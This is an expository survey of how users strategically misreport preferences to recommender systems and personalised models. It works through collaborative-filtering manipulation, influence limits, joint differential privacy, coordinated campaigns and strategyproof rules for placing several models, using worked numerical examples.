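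In one example, a film platform recognises three types of user, who like only horror, only comedy, or both equally. The platform earns 1 for every click. The user gains 1 by clicking on a film they like and loses 1 by clicking on one they dislike. Suppose the platform has 100 horror films and 100 comedies, and a user likes 80 of the horror films and 10 of the comedies.

If the user clicks on every film they like, their clicks include both kinds, and the platform classifies them as liking both equally. It then recommends equal numbers of each, and the user likes 45 per cent of the recommendations. If the user instead ignores the 10 comedies, the platform classifies them as a horror fan and recommends almost only horror, of which they like 80 per cent.

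The user's clicks are now false reports, because they hide a liking for 10 comedies. But the platform gains too, because its click rate rises from 45 to 80 per cent. The user's false reports have corrected for a list of types too coarse to describe the user. Cen and colleagues prove that strategic behaviour never lowers the platform's payoff under a fixed algorithm if both sides have the same payoffs. The same is true in cases like this one, where the platform values all clicks equally but the user regrets some of them.

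The false clicks do harm when the platform uses the data for another purpose. Suppose a different user likes 60 of the 100 horror films and 50 of the 100 comedies, and so clicks only on horror. The platform considers removing toxic films, which include 30 horror films that this user likes and 45 comedies that they dislike. In the platform's data, this user never clicks on comedies and likes only 30 of the 70 remaining horror films, so the platform expects the click rate to fall from 60 to 43 per cent.

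In fact, the user would start clicking only on comedies, because they like 50 of the 55 that remain. The click rate would rise to 91 per cent, but the old data contain no sign of this. Cen and colleagues prove that such predictions can be badly wrong even if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the platform can model nearly any pattern of behaviour. If users are naive, a platform with equally detailed models can accurately predict the effect of most changes.

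Adding a user type can also make users distort their clicks more, which can lower the platform's payoff. This may happen when the new type fits their behaviour more closely than the type they have been imitating but leads to worse recommendations.

### How a platform can make honest clicks worthwhile

A platform could try to learn from behaviour that users don't think to control, such as how long they pause on a post. Cen and colleagues warn that users will adapt once they find out, after which the platform and its users keep trying to outwit each other and trust erodes. They suggest making honesty worthwhile instead. They call a platform trustworthy if users can't gain by behaving strategically and naive users receive at least some minimum benefit. Without the second condition, a platform that recommends only videos everyone dislikes would qualify, because nobody would have a reason to be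 strategic.

Users may not get all of that benefit, for several reasons. The platform may have no type that fits them, as in the film example. It may lack information that changes from day to day, such as whether someone wants a documentary or light entertainment. Some people keep two YouTube accounts for this reason. The algorithm may also give too much weight to a single click, so that clicking on one cat video fills the feed with cat videos.

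Cen and colleagues recommend letting users choose among several algorithms and giving them ways to provide meaningful feedback. A user who can pick a feed to suit their mood has less reason to ignore a video they want to watch in order to protect their future recommendations.

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, study how people behave before a platform has learned their tastes. In a large online survey, they found that users choose content partly to influence later recommendations. They model this as a signalling game, in which one side's actions reveal information that the other side lacks. The platform commits to a recommendation policy, shows the user some content in a "cold start" phase, and then treats the user's choices as noisy signals of their taste.

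Users in this model, particularly minorities, may exaggerate how much they differ from other people. For example, a jazz fan who also enjoys the current number one hit might skip it so that the platform does not take them for a pop listener. The fan gives up a song they like to get better recommendations later.

A talk summary from Caltech's Linde Institute lists three remedies the researchers propose. The platform could use prior information about people's preferences. It could tell users that it will not base recommendations on content that everybody likes, so the jazz fan could enjoy the hit without affecting later recommendations. Or it could start with content the user will probably like that is also personal enough to be informative.

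### Personal models from providers with their own aims

In the film example, the platform's interests were close to the user's. A company may instead want people to buy its products or vote for its candidate, and a personal model could help it influence each person separately. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) show in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* that competition can protect users even if no provider shares their aims.

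In the model, several AI providers have information that users need for a decision. Each provider commits to rules for how its chatbot will converse, and each user chooses the most useful chatbot. Providers care only about what users do. Depending on the version of the model, providers either can set separate rules for each user or must apply the same rules to everyone.

The following example adds numbers to a case from Collina and colleagues. Two users each face 20 options, only one of which is right. Both providers know the right option, but the users have no information about which it is. A user gains 1 by choosing the right option, 0 by choosing a wrong one, and 0.1 by choosing nothing. Without help, the users choose nothing, because a guess is worth only 0.05 on average.

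The first provider gains 1/3 if the first user chooses correctly and 2/3 if the second user chooses nothing. The second provider gains 1/3 if the second user chooses correctly and 2/3 if the first user chooses nothing.

If both chatbots must treat all users alike, one possible equilibrium is that neither provider reveals the answer. A provider that revealed it would inform both users, gaining 1/3 from the user it wants to inform but losing 2/3 from the other. In this equilibrium, both users stay at 0.1.

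With personal models, the first provider can tell the first user the answer without telling the second. The second provider tells only the second user, so both users choose correctly and gain 1. Each provider earns 1/3, down from 2/3 when both kept silent, but neither can do better by withholding the answer from the user it wants to inform.

For the general result, Collina and colleagues assume that each provider's payoff is a sum of separate parts, one for each user. They also assume that each user's interests are a mixture, with positive weights, of what different providers want from that user, so no single provider has to share the user's aims. Under these conditions, in every equilibrium of the game with personal models, every user does at least as well as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that has only the information all these providers share. If the conditions hold only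 approximately, the guarantee weakens slightly.

To test the second assumption, Collina and colleagues used survey data on public opinion, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Mixtures of the models' preferences approximated the groups' preferences well. The fit improved as they added models, but it was worse for some groups than for others.

This result depends on competition. Collina and colleagues point to earlier research in which a single provider that communicates privately with each person can exploit them individually by tailoring what it reveals. Their model also doesn't address whether users would report their preferences honestly, because the providers don't have to learn what users want. If a provider had to learn this from users' answers, a user who distrusted its aims might still have a reason to mislead it.

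### Evidence that people steer their recommendations

The music experiment by Cen and colleagues tested whether people adapt their behaviour to the algorithm, as the model with horror films and comedies predicts. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random regardless of what the participant did, so any difference between groups had to come from what the researchers told them.

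A random half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others had heard that the study was about the general population's taste in music. In the first session, everyone was supposed to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before the second session, a random third learned that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third learned that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest received no such information.

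The researchers analysed data from 657 of the 750 participants after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. The table shows the average differences between groups in the second session.

| Comparison | Likes and dislikes | Songs skipped within 5 seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected recommendations, compared with did not | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |
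| Told that likes count, compared with no information | +2.9 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Told that listening time counts, compared with no information | −3.0 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

On average, participants liked or disliked 11.7 songs if they had heard that likes count and 6.4 if they had heard that listening time counts. (These averages give a ratio of 1.8, slightly below the 1.9 in the paper's abstract.)

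Cen and colleagues argue that participants weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Nobody had mentioned the player's other buttons, such as pause and rewind, yet people who expected recommendations used them more. People who heard that listening time counts also pressed "like" and "dislike" less often, although their instructions did not mention these buttons.

Participants changed their behaviour when they learned what the algorithm used, even when they expected no recommendations in return. This result fits the strategic explanation less well. If people used the information to get better recommendations, it should have affected them more when they expected to receive recommendations, but the experiment found no clear evidence that it did. Those who expected nothing may have acted out of habit or a wish to be helpful.

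The benefit of good recommendations seemed to influence how participants behaved. Among people who used music services more than once a week, those who expected recommendations gave 4.7 more likes and dislikes than those who did not. Among less frequent users, the difference was 1.5. Age affected how participants responded to the prospect of recommendations more than whether they did. Those under 35 mainly skipped songs quickly, while older participants mainly used the like and dislike buttons more.

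The finding that nearly half of the participants act strategically on real platforms is less certain than the experimental results. It comes from written answers to an open question, which ChatGPT classified in ten separate sessions. On average, ChatGPT classified 47 per cent of the answers as strategic, 28 per cent as non-strategic and 25 per cent as unclear. The strategic share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between sessions, so another classification method might give a quite different result. The wording of the question also suggested examples of strategic behaviour.

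One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk, and explained that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others used private browsing to keep a passing interest out of their profile, or opened extra accounts so that links from friends would not affect their recommendations. Another clicked "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on ones they enjoyed, to keep YouTube from learning their tastes too well.

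The thumbs-up for the Blink-182 song misreports the listener's opinion of that song, but it gives the algorithm accurate information about the listener, who loves the band and punk in general. A system that used the thumbs-up to recommend similar music would serve this listener well, while one that replayed the song would not.

### The view that strategic users are rare

Three Google researchers, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), write in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that strategic behaviour by users, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited". They think users mostly pick what they like best from the options in front of them, and that few have the patience or knowledge to reason about the whole system. They expect more strategic behaviour from the people who create and sell content, whose income depends on it. This is an informed judgment, but they offer no data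 on users to support it.

Part of the disagreement is about what "strategic" means. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a listener who plays a song they don't much like because they hope to hear others by the same artist. Cen and colleagues would call this strategic. Boutilier and colleagues do not if the listener believes that the algorithm is fixed or is trying to help, because the listener is then only planning ahead. They do call it strategic if, for example, the listener is resisting a platform that the listener believes is promoting certain songs for its own reasons.

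The distinction makes little difference to a designer interpreting the data. In both cases, the listener played a song for a reason other than enjoying it, and a system that treats the play as a sign of enjoyment will be wrong. The two groups also suggest similar remedies. Boutilier and colleagues expect users to put less effort into manipulation if they can state their preferences directly and the system explains its recommendations.

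It remains uncertain how common such behaviour is on real platforms. The music experiment was short, and participants were told what the algorithm used, whereas users of real platforms usually have to guess. Cen and colleagues therefore call for field experiments. They suspect that users are more strategic on services such as TikTok, where people are more aware of the algorithm.

More recent survey evidence also suggests that strategic users are not rare. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) reports that 32 of 100 surveyed users of recommendation platforms had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds.

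## How one user's answers reach other people's recommendations

Most recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one user will like from other users' ratings, so people who try to influence other users' feeds can succeed. In the survey from *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 57 of the 100 participants thought that their interactions affected other people's recommendations, and 15 thought that they did not.

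### Influence through similar users

Nearest-neighbour methods find people whose past ratings resemble a user's and recommend what those people liked. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, describe a simple version. The similarity of two users is the number of items they rated the same way minus the number they rated differently. To predict whether a user will like an item, the system copies the rating of the most similar user who has rated it, or averages their ratings if several users tie.

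In the following example, Ana has not yet seen films D and E.

| User | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | like | like | dislike | ? | ? |
| Ben | like | like | ? | like | dislike |
| Cara, honest | like | like | like | dislike | like |
| Cara, with one false rating | like | like | dislike | dislike | like |

If Cara is honest, Ben's similarity to Ana is 2 and Cara's is 1, so the system follows Ben's ratings and recommends film D to Ana. If Cara falsely reports disliking film C, without changing any rating of D or E, her similarity to Ana rises to 3 and the system recommends film E instead.

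Real systems usually average over more neighbours, which weakens any one person's influence, but a vendor can open many accounts. According to Yan and Van Roy, a vendor can attack effectively by having each fake account praise the vendor's products and rate everything else as honest users do. They also report that manipulators got Amazon to recommend a sex manual for gay men to people who had viewed a spiritual guide by a well-known Christian evangelist.

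### Influence through shared item factors

Matrix factorisation gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, called factors. The predicted rating is the sum of the products of matching numbers. Chien, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Private Alternating Least Squares*, build on a standard way of finding these numbers, which alternates between two steps. With one factor, and without a penalty that keeps the numbers small, the steps are

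uᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼMᵢⱼ / Σⱼ vⱼ²  and  vⱼ = Σᵢ uᵢMᵢⱼ / Σᵢ uᵢ².

Here Mᵢⱼ is user i's rating of item j, uᵢ is the user's factor and vⱼ is the item's. A user's factor depends on their own ratings and on the item factors, which depend on the ratings of everyone who rated those items. The system uses the item factors in predictions for all users.

Suppose the factor measures a taste for horror, and ratings are points above or below average. Ben's factor is 1 and Cara's is 2, and they rate a new film +1 and +2. The film's factor is then (1 × 1 + 2 × 2)/(1² + 2²) = 1. Ana's factor is also 1, so the system predicts she will rate the film +1. If Cara reports −2 instead, the film's factor and Ana's predicted rating both fall to −0.6.

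Cara's rating counts twice as much as Ben's because Cara's factor is twice as large. The direction of the effect depends on the factor's sign, so a high rating from someone with a factor of −1, who dislikes horror, would make the system less likely to recommend the film to horror fans. A campaigner who wants to promote a film to an audience therefore has to appear to share that audience's tastes.

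One person's influence shrinks as more people rate the item. If 1,000 people, each with a factor of 1, have rated a film, changing one rating by 3 points moves the film's factor by 0.003. One person can move the factor of a rarely rated item much further, and there are many such items. Chien and colleagues report that in MovieLens 10M, a widely used set of film ratings, the top 20 per cent of films account for more than 85 per cent of the ratings.

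### How far false ratings can distort predictions

Yan and Van Roy prove a limit on manipulation for a class of algorithms they call linear. These algorithms learn how probable each possible list of ratings is. Suppose such an algorithm would learn the probabilities P from the honest profiles alone and Q from the false ones alone. If a share r of all profiles is false, it learns the weighted average (1 − r)P + rQ from both together. The average distortion over a user's first n ratings is then at most

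(1/n) ln(1/(1 − r)).

Distortion here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The limit holds because the weighted average gives every list of ratings at least 1 − r times its probability under P. The total distortion over a user's ratings therefore can't exceed ln(1/(1 − r)), so the limit on the average falls as the user rates more items. In effect, false profiles make bad predictions for honest users, and the algorithm gives those profiles less weight after each mistake.

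For example, suppose a system predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80 per cent of the time when there is no manipulation. If 10 per cent of profiles are false, its average accuracy for a user with 22 ratings is still at least 75 per cent. If half the profiles are false, the user needs 139 ratings for the same guarantee. If one profile in a million is false, even the first prediction loses at most 0.07 percentage points of accuracy.

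The limit applies to an average, so the distortion could fall mostly on the one product a vendor wants to sell. The proof also assumes that the user's ratings follow the patterns in the honest data, so it guarantees little for someone with unique tastes.

With nearest-neighbour methods, by contrast, rating more items does not necessarily protect a user from manipulation. In Yan and Van Roy's counterexample, manipulators copy every honest profile and fill its gaps with false ratings. As a user rates more items, honest and false neighbours drop out at the same rate, so the false ones keep their share of the neighbourhood. For half of the items, the system predicts 2/3 when the correct answer is 1, however many ratings the user supplies.

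Yan and Van Roy also tested three algorithms on Netflix ratings, with 4,000 honest profiles and up to 4,000 false ones that promoted half of the films. For users with many ratings, the false profiles distorted the nearest-neighbour algorithm's predictions much more than those of the other two, whose distortion stayed below the theoretical limit. These two algorithms were also more accurate for the same users, though none of the three was as accurate as Netflix's own system.

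### Making raters earn their influence

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes an influence limiter, which bases each rater's influence on how useful their earlier ratings were. The system tracks this separately for each target user. When a rater judges an item, the system records how much the rating changes the prediction for the target. If the target later rates the item, the system checks whether the change made the prediction better or worse.

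The limiter restricts a rater's influence on the next item so that the damage can't exceed the good they have done so far plus a small allowance. To keep the total damage from K fake accounts below c, each account gets an allowance of c/K. With K = 1,000 and c = 1, a new account can do up to 0.001 units of damage. An account that has reduced the target's prediction errors by 0.3 units can do up to 0.301.

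A rater who wants as much influence as possible should therefore rate honestly. As with Hao and Duan's weights for labelers, a campaigner can build up influence through honest ratings and then use it to rate dishonestly, but their earlier help offsets all of the damage except the allowance. Help is measured against the target's own ratings, so a jazz fan can keep their influence over other jazz fans even if most users dislike jazz.

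This protection requires the system to ignore much of what honest newcomers report. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost per honest rater is at most of order log(K/c), and that any equally robust method must lose that much in the worst case. With c = 1, protecting against a million fake accounts loses about twice as much information as protecting against a thousand. If attackers can open unlimited accounts, no useful recommender can be robust, because it takes many ratings to tell an informed rater from a lucky guesser.

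The limiter also counts only the immediate effect of a rating. Someone could still submit a rating that does little harm now but misleads the algorithm when it processes later ones. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) gives a guaranteed limit on the damage per malicious user in a related problem, where people repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes.

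### Joint differential privacy

Differential privacy is another way to limit a user's influence. A randomised algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε, which is about 1 + ε when ε is small. This is meant to stop the results from revealing anyone's data, but a person also can't do much to manipulate a result that hardly depends on their data.

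This requirement is too strict for recommendations because under it, as *Differentially Private Matrix Completion Revisited* (2017) points out, a user's predicted ratings could hardly depend on their own tastes. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) therefore introduced joint differential privacy, which lets a user's data affect their own output freely but requires everyone else's outputs, taken together, to be differentially private with respect to that data.

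This limits what a user can gain from the other-output motive. Let w, on a scale from 0 to 1, measure how much user i likes the outputs that other people receive. Let hᵢ be the honest report and rᵢ a false one. The false report makes each possible set of other people's outputs at most e^ε times as likely, so it also multiplies the average of w by at most e^ε:

E[w | rᵢ] ≤ e^ε E[w | hᵢ].

Subtracting E[w | hᵢ] from both sides gives

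E[w | rᵢ] − E[w | hᵢ] ≤ (e^ε − 1) E[w | hᵢ] ≤ e^ε − 1.

With ε = 0.1, the gain is at most 0.105. (The full definition also allows a small extra probability δ, which adds at most δ to the gain.)

The same argument does not work for the own-output motive, because joint differential privacy does not limit how user i's report changes user i's own output. For example, the chatbot that moves only 80 per cent of the way from its default towards a user's answers satisfies joint differential privacy with ε = 0, because nobody's answers affect anyone else. But the user who wants 9 still gains by reporting 10.

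To deal with both motives, a designer must also make each person's own output a good response to what others receive. Kearns and colleagues study this in large games, where many players each have little effect on any other player's payoff, such as drivers choosing routes through a city. A navigation service could collect every driver's destination and suggest a route to each. If the suggestions satisfy joint differential privacy and no driver can gain more than β by taking a different route, then using the service and following its advice is within ε + δ + β of a driver's best option.

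Kearns and colleagues assume that players can refuse to use the service but can't lie to it. In their survey *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, Pai and Roth (2013) state a version that covers false reports, with a margin of 2ε + β. In games with N players where one player's effect on another is of order 1/N, the margin can shrink in proportion to 1/N^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many players.

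A large population alone does not remove the incentive to lie. Both papers give an example in which 101 people could all go to the beach or all go to the mountains. Everyone wants company, and 51 prefer the mountains to the beach. A badly designed service sends everyone to the place the minority prefers, which is the beach. Those who prefer the mountains each get a payoff of 5. If one of them claims to prefer the beach, the mountains become the reported minority's choice, so the service sends everyone there and the liar gets 10. Cara's false rating had a similarly abrupt effect because it changed which neighbour the system followed.

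Joint differential privacy prevents such jumps by requiring each report to have only a small effect on the probabilities of other people's outputs. But it gives little protection against groups, because k people acting together can multiply the probability of an output by e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, ten people could make an output they like 2.7 times as likely.

Pai and Roth note another drawback of ordinary differential privacy. It makes every report nearly optimal for the user, including a random one. In a recommender with joint differential privacy, users still have a reason to answer honestly if doing so improves their own recommendations.

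### Private recommenders in practice

Chien and colleagues apply joint differential privacy to matrix factorisation. Their system computes each user's factors from that user's own ratings without adding noise. It adds random noise when it computes the item factors, since these carry information from one user to another. It also caps the size of each rating, the size of each user's factors and the number of ratings it uses from each user.

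The noise is equally large for every item, so it overwhelms the few ratings of obscure films. Chien and colleagues therefore compute factors only for popular films and use each user's average rating as the prediction for the rest. This stops a handful of people from promoting an obscure film, which would otherwise be easy, but it also stops the system from recommending the film to the people who would like it.

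On MovieLens 10M, the system matched the accuracy of the best earlier private method with only 23 per cent of the users. It was also nearly as accurate as a system without privacy, especially when ε was 10 or more. At ε = 10, however, the formula gives little protection against lying, because it limits the effect of one user's false ratings only to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Even at ε = 1, those ratings could in principle multiply the expected number of people who see a film by 2.7. These are worst cases, and one person's actual influence is probably far smaller.

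*Private Model Personalization Revisited* (2025) analyses a similar division, in which the system publishes a private version of the shared part and fits a personal part for each user. In its error bound, the error added by privacy is inversely proportional to the product of the number of users and ε. A service with more users can therefore use a smaller ε, which limits each user's influence more tightly, for the same added error.

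For nearest-neighbour methods, *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) proposes using the same neighbours for many recommendations. Fewer people then need noise added to their data to protect them, and recommendations are more accurate than if the system added noise to everyone's data. But this concentrates influence over recommendations in fewer people.

### When users promote content together

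Coordinated users can influence recommendations much more than one person can. TikTok users, for example, have organised to engage with books by marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses these books. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* models such campaigns. In the model, the system breaks the table of ratings into patterns, measures the strength of each by its singular value, and ignores those below a threshold. The threshold reflects the limit on how much the system can learn about its users.

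Suppose 100 people rate a popular film 5 and have no interest in a niche film, while four people rate the niche film 5 and have no interest in the popular one. The strengths of the two patterns are 5√100 = 50 and 5√4 = 10. If the threshold is 20, the system ignores the niche pattern. It then predicts that the four niche fans would rate both films 0, and breaks the tie by recommending the popular one. The table shows what happens if some of the majority also rate the niche film highly.

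| Majority users who take part | Their rating of the niche film | Strength of the weaker pattern | Film the niche fans get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | Popular |
| 50 | 3 | 17.2 | Popular |
| 50 | 4 | 20.5 | Niche |
| 100 | 4 | 7.8 | Popular |

The campaign succeeds when 50 people rate the niche film 4 but fails when all 100 do, because the two films' ratings are then so similar that the system treats them as almost one pattern. The false rating must also stay below the 5 that participants give the popular film, or the system would start recommending the niche film to them too.

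When the campaign works, the niche fans get what they want and nobody else's recommendations get worse. Participants gain nothing themselves, so they have a reason to join only if they care about the niche fans. In this model, caring slightly is enough because taking part has no downside for them. A platform that wants accurate recommendations also benefits. So does one that earns money from engagement, since the sum of all ratings rises from 520 to 720.

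The paper proves that such campaigns work under stricter conditions than this example needs. It also gives a method for calculating a suitable false rating, which still works if the participants are slightly wrong about other users' tastes and the threshold. Fans of other niche items that the system ignores gain nothing.

The researchers tested the idea in a simulation using data from the book site Goodreads. They trained a small language model on the histories of 85,238 users to pick two of four young-adult books for each user. In the simulated campaign, 80 per cent of the users who liked very popular books each added one of ten little-known books to their shelves, along with older books by the same group of authors.

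Without the campaign, the model recommended the target books to between 7 and 58 per cent of the test users who had shelved them, depending on the author. With the smallest version of the campaign, this rose to between 90 and 100 per cent. Overall accuracy fell by at most 0.2 per cent.

There were only 10 to 26 such test users per author, and few real campaigns could recruit 80 per cent of mainstream readers. The accuracy figure is also weak evidence of whether the model recommended the target books to people who did not want them, because the wrong options in the test were random books and would seldom have included the target books.

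In the survey, 20 of the 100 participants said they had interacted with content to make it appear in other people's feeds, and 16 of them mentioned promoting sources they liked or morally supported. In answer to another question, 20 participants said they had avoided content so that others would see less of it, eight of them to limit the spread of material they considered harmful. A limit on influence strict enough to stop a vendor's 50 fake accounts would also stop 50 sincere readers.

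## One model per group of users

A system can also fit a few models and give each user the one that suits them best. For example, a company with a million users might train five versions of its chatbot. The designer chooses the number of groups, K, which can range from one (a single shared model) to the number of users (a separate model for each).

Park and colleagues propose groups for language models because fine-tuning a model for every individual may be impractical. Their method reuses the shared representation that condenses each reply into k numbers. It then looks for K sets of k weights, one set per group, that maximise

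(1/N) Σᵢ max_g Σⱼ log P_g(answer j of user i),

where P_g is the probability that the reward model of group g gives to an answer. The inner sum measures how well one group's model explains a user's answers, and the maximum places the user in the group whose model explains them best. In practice, the system alternates between estimating each user's group from the current models and refitting each model to its users. Nobody has to define the groups beforehand.

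Park and colleagues also bound the average reward that users lose. Without constants, logarithms and the error in the shared representation, the bound is of order

(kK/N_p + D²)^(1/4),

where N_p is again the number of comparisons per user. D measures how poorly users match their groups. For each user, it takes the largest gap that any allowed reward model shows between its fit to that user's answers and its fit to the group's pooled answers, and then averages these gaps over all users. More groups raise the first term, the variance, because the system has more weights to estimate. They lower D, the bias, because the members of each group are more alike.

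The bound shows the direction of this trade-off, but not that grouping is more accurate than personal models. Even if every group were perfectly uniform, halving the bound would take 16 times as many comparisons from each user, compared with four times for personal models. Park and colleagues attribute the slower rate mainly to their proof, which must cover every possible way of sorting users into groups.

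Simulations in *Black-Box Test-Time Personalization* (2026) give more direct evidence that pooling within a group helps. Each group had 2 to 16 simulated users who agreed on which options were better, but not on how much better. In every setting, users lost less reward on average when the system learned from the whole group than when it learned from each user separately, and larger groups gained more. However, the researchers told the system which users belonged together, whereas a real system usually has to infer this from people's answers. That gives people a new reason to lie.

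### A lie that redraws the groups

Suppose four users want the values 0, 6, 6 and 10 on a scale without limits. The system places two models to minimise the total distance between each report and the nearer model. This puts each model at the median of its group.

| Report of the user who wants 10 | Groups | Models | Distance for the user who wants 0 | Distance for the user who wants 10 | Total distance |
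|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (honest) | 0 / 6, 6, 10 | 0 and 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 13 | 0, 6, 6 / 13 | 6 and 13 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

If everyone is honest, grouping the last user with the two who want 6 gives the last user a model 4 away from what they want. Grouping the first user, who wants 0, with those two would give the first user a model 6 away, so the system gives the first user a separate model. If the last user reports 13, they appear to be 7 away from the middle group, so the system gives them the separate model instead. The liar's model is then 1 closer to what they want, and the first user's is 6 further away.

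The last user would gain nothing from this lie with either a single model or one model per user. A single model at the median would stay at 6 whether this user reported 10 or 13, and with four separate models the user would already have a model at 10. *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money* (Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2013) traces the problem to the division into groups. Using the median keeps users from gaining by exaggerating within a fixed group, but the system has to derive the groups from the same reports.

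The user who wants 0 can also retaliate by reporting −2. The system then moves the separate model back to them, and they end up 2 away instead of 6. The user who wants 10 is again 4 away, and the total distance is 6 instead of the original 4.

When there are many users, one person can rarely change how they are grouped. If each of the four users were replaced by 1,000 people with the same preference, at least 834 of the 1,000 who want 10 would have to report 13 to get the separate model. The incentive to misreport therefore matters most when there are few users, when two ways of grouping them are almost equally good, or when people coordinate.

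A campaigner can also join a group by answering as its members do. If each model is an average and the K groups are equally large, a false report moves the group's model K times as far as it would move one shared average. But it affects only 1/K as many people, unless it also changes how users are grouped.

### What strategyproof rules can achieve

Placing several models on a scale is the same problem as placing several libraries along a street when everyone uses the nearest one. The table lists proven results for strategyproof rules without payments. Each ratio is a rule's total distance from users to their nearest model divided by the smallest possible total, in the worst case for n users.

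| Number of models | Rules without randomness, on a line | Rules with randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, with the median | No improvement possible |
| 2 | n − 2, the best possible for five or more users | The best ratio lies between 1.21 and 3.67 |
| K, if 3 or more | No limit for any rule that treats everyone alike | At most 4K, if the system decides which model each user gets |

Procaccia and Tennenholtz propose placing two models, one at the lowest report and one at the highest. The users at the extremes then have exactly what they want, and anyone in between can only push a model further away by misreporting. In the four-user example, this puts the models at 0 and 10. The two users who want 6 are each 4 away, so the total distance is 8, twice the minimum.

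The two-extremes rule can give much worse results with more users. Suppose one user wants 0, one wants 10 and 98 want 5. Models at 5 and 10 would leave only one user dissatisfied, with a total distance of 5. The rule instead puts the models at 0 and 10, so each of the 98 users in the middle is 5 away from the nearest model, for a total of 490.

Fotakis and Tzamos (2012), in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games*, studied strategyproof rules that use no randomness and have a bounded ratio (one with a limit that depends only on the numbers of users and models). They proved that with two models on a line and at least five users, every such rule either always chooses the two extremes or has a dictator, one fixed user who always gets a model exactly where they ask.

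A rule with a dictator still has to place the second model. Suppose the dictator is one of the users who want 6. One known rule finds the report furthest from the dictator and places the second model on that side. The model's distance from the dictator is either the distance to that report or twice the distance to the furthest report on the other side, whichever is larger. Here the furthest reports are 6 away on the left and 4 away on the right, so the second model goes 8 to the left, at −2. If the user who wants 10 reports 13, the model moves to the right side but lands at 18, which is too far away to help them. This overshooting removes the reason to exaggerate, but the rule's ratio can reach n − 1.

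Fotakis and Tzamos showed that for three or more models on a line, no deterministic strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike has a bounded ratio, even with only one more user than there are models. They also showed that the problem is harder in general metric spaces, where no deterministic strategyproof rule for two models has a bounded ratio, even if it treats users differently. They proved this using only three users on a star, a set of streets that meet at one point.

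These impossibility results depend heavily on requiring a bounded ratio. If users have no more than K different wishes, K models can satisfy everyone and the smallest possible total distance is zero, so a rule with a bounded ratio must also achieve zero. A rule that places two models at the 25th and 75th of 100 ranked reports fails this test, because if 80 users want 0 and 20 want 10, it puts both models at 0.

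But this rule is strategyproof, because a user who misreports can only push the models on either side further away. It also works for any number of models. With the 98 users who want 5, it gives a total distance of 10, compared with 490 when the models are placed at the two extremes. A designer who knows roughly how tastes are spread might reasonably prefer it.

If the designer wants to minimise the largest distance that any user faces, the two-extremes rule keeps it to at most twice the smallest possible, however many users there are. Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower multiple, and gave a randomised strategyproof rule that achieves 5/3 times the minimum.

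Tolerating some lies is not enough to remove the difficulty. *Constant-Approximate and Constant-Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (Fullerton, Hu and Plaxton, 2025) lets users improve their outcome by up to a constant factor by lying, much as α-strategyproofness does. Deterministic rules for two facilities on a line still have a ratio of order n. The paper obtains a constant ratio by also allowing the facilities, but not the users, to be placed off the line. For a preference model, this might mean giving even the best-matched users something slightly different from what they want.

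### Choosing the models partly at random

Randomizing the placement helps more. The Proportional mechanism, which Pinyan Lu and colleagues introduced in 2010, picks one user at random and places a model at that user's report. It then picks a second user, with probability proportional to the distance of their report from the first, and places the other model at the second report.

In the four-user example, the expected total distance is 5.6, compared with a minimum of 4. The user who wants 10 has an expected distance of 1.7 if they report honestly and 3.4 if they report 13. Exaggerating makes the system more likely to choose this user's report, but the model is then placed at 13 instead of 10.

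The expected total distance under this mechanism is at most four times the minimum, regardless of the number of users. *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (Ma and Peng, 2026) reduces this factor to 11/3 for preferences in ordinary space with any number of dimensions. Its rule uses the Proportional mechanism two thirds of the time. Otherwise it draws a pair of users at once, with probability proportional to the distance between them.

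The combination works because the Proportional mechanism does worst when nearly all users are very close to one of the two best model locations, while drawing pairs does worst when many users are far from both. Ma and Peng also proved that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below about 1.21, which leaves a wide gap. A good average may not satisfy users if an unlucky draw gives them a model that suits few people.

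With more than two models, the Proportional mechanism is no longer strategyproof if users can choose freely among the models. Fotakis and Tzamos had shown earlier that a version in which the system assigns each user a model is strategyproof for any number of models. Its ratio is at most 4K for K models, or 20 for five. Assigning the models can stop a user from distorting them with a false report and then picking one that suits their real taste.

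This fits Park and colleagues' method, which assigns users to groups based on their answers. A service that lets users switch versions would lose this protection. But controlling the assignment isn't enough by itself. In the original four-user example, the person who reports 13 gains even if the system makes them use the model at 13.

### Checking each participant against the others

Federated learning systems can also compare what a participant sends with what the others send. In *Performative Personalization Incentivizes Truthfulness in Federated Learning*, Patel and Murhekar study participants who may send false information to steer the learned model. Their "leave-one-out consensus" mechanism prevents any one participant from gaining through a harmful false report and identifies the participant who sent it.

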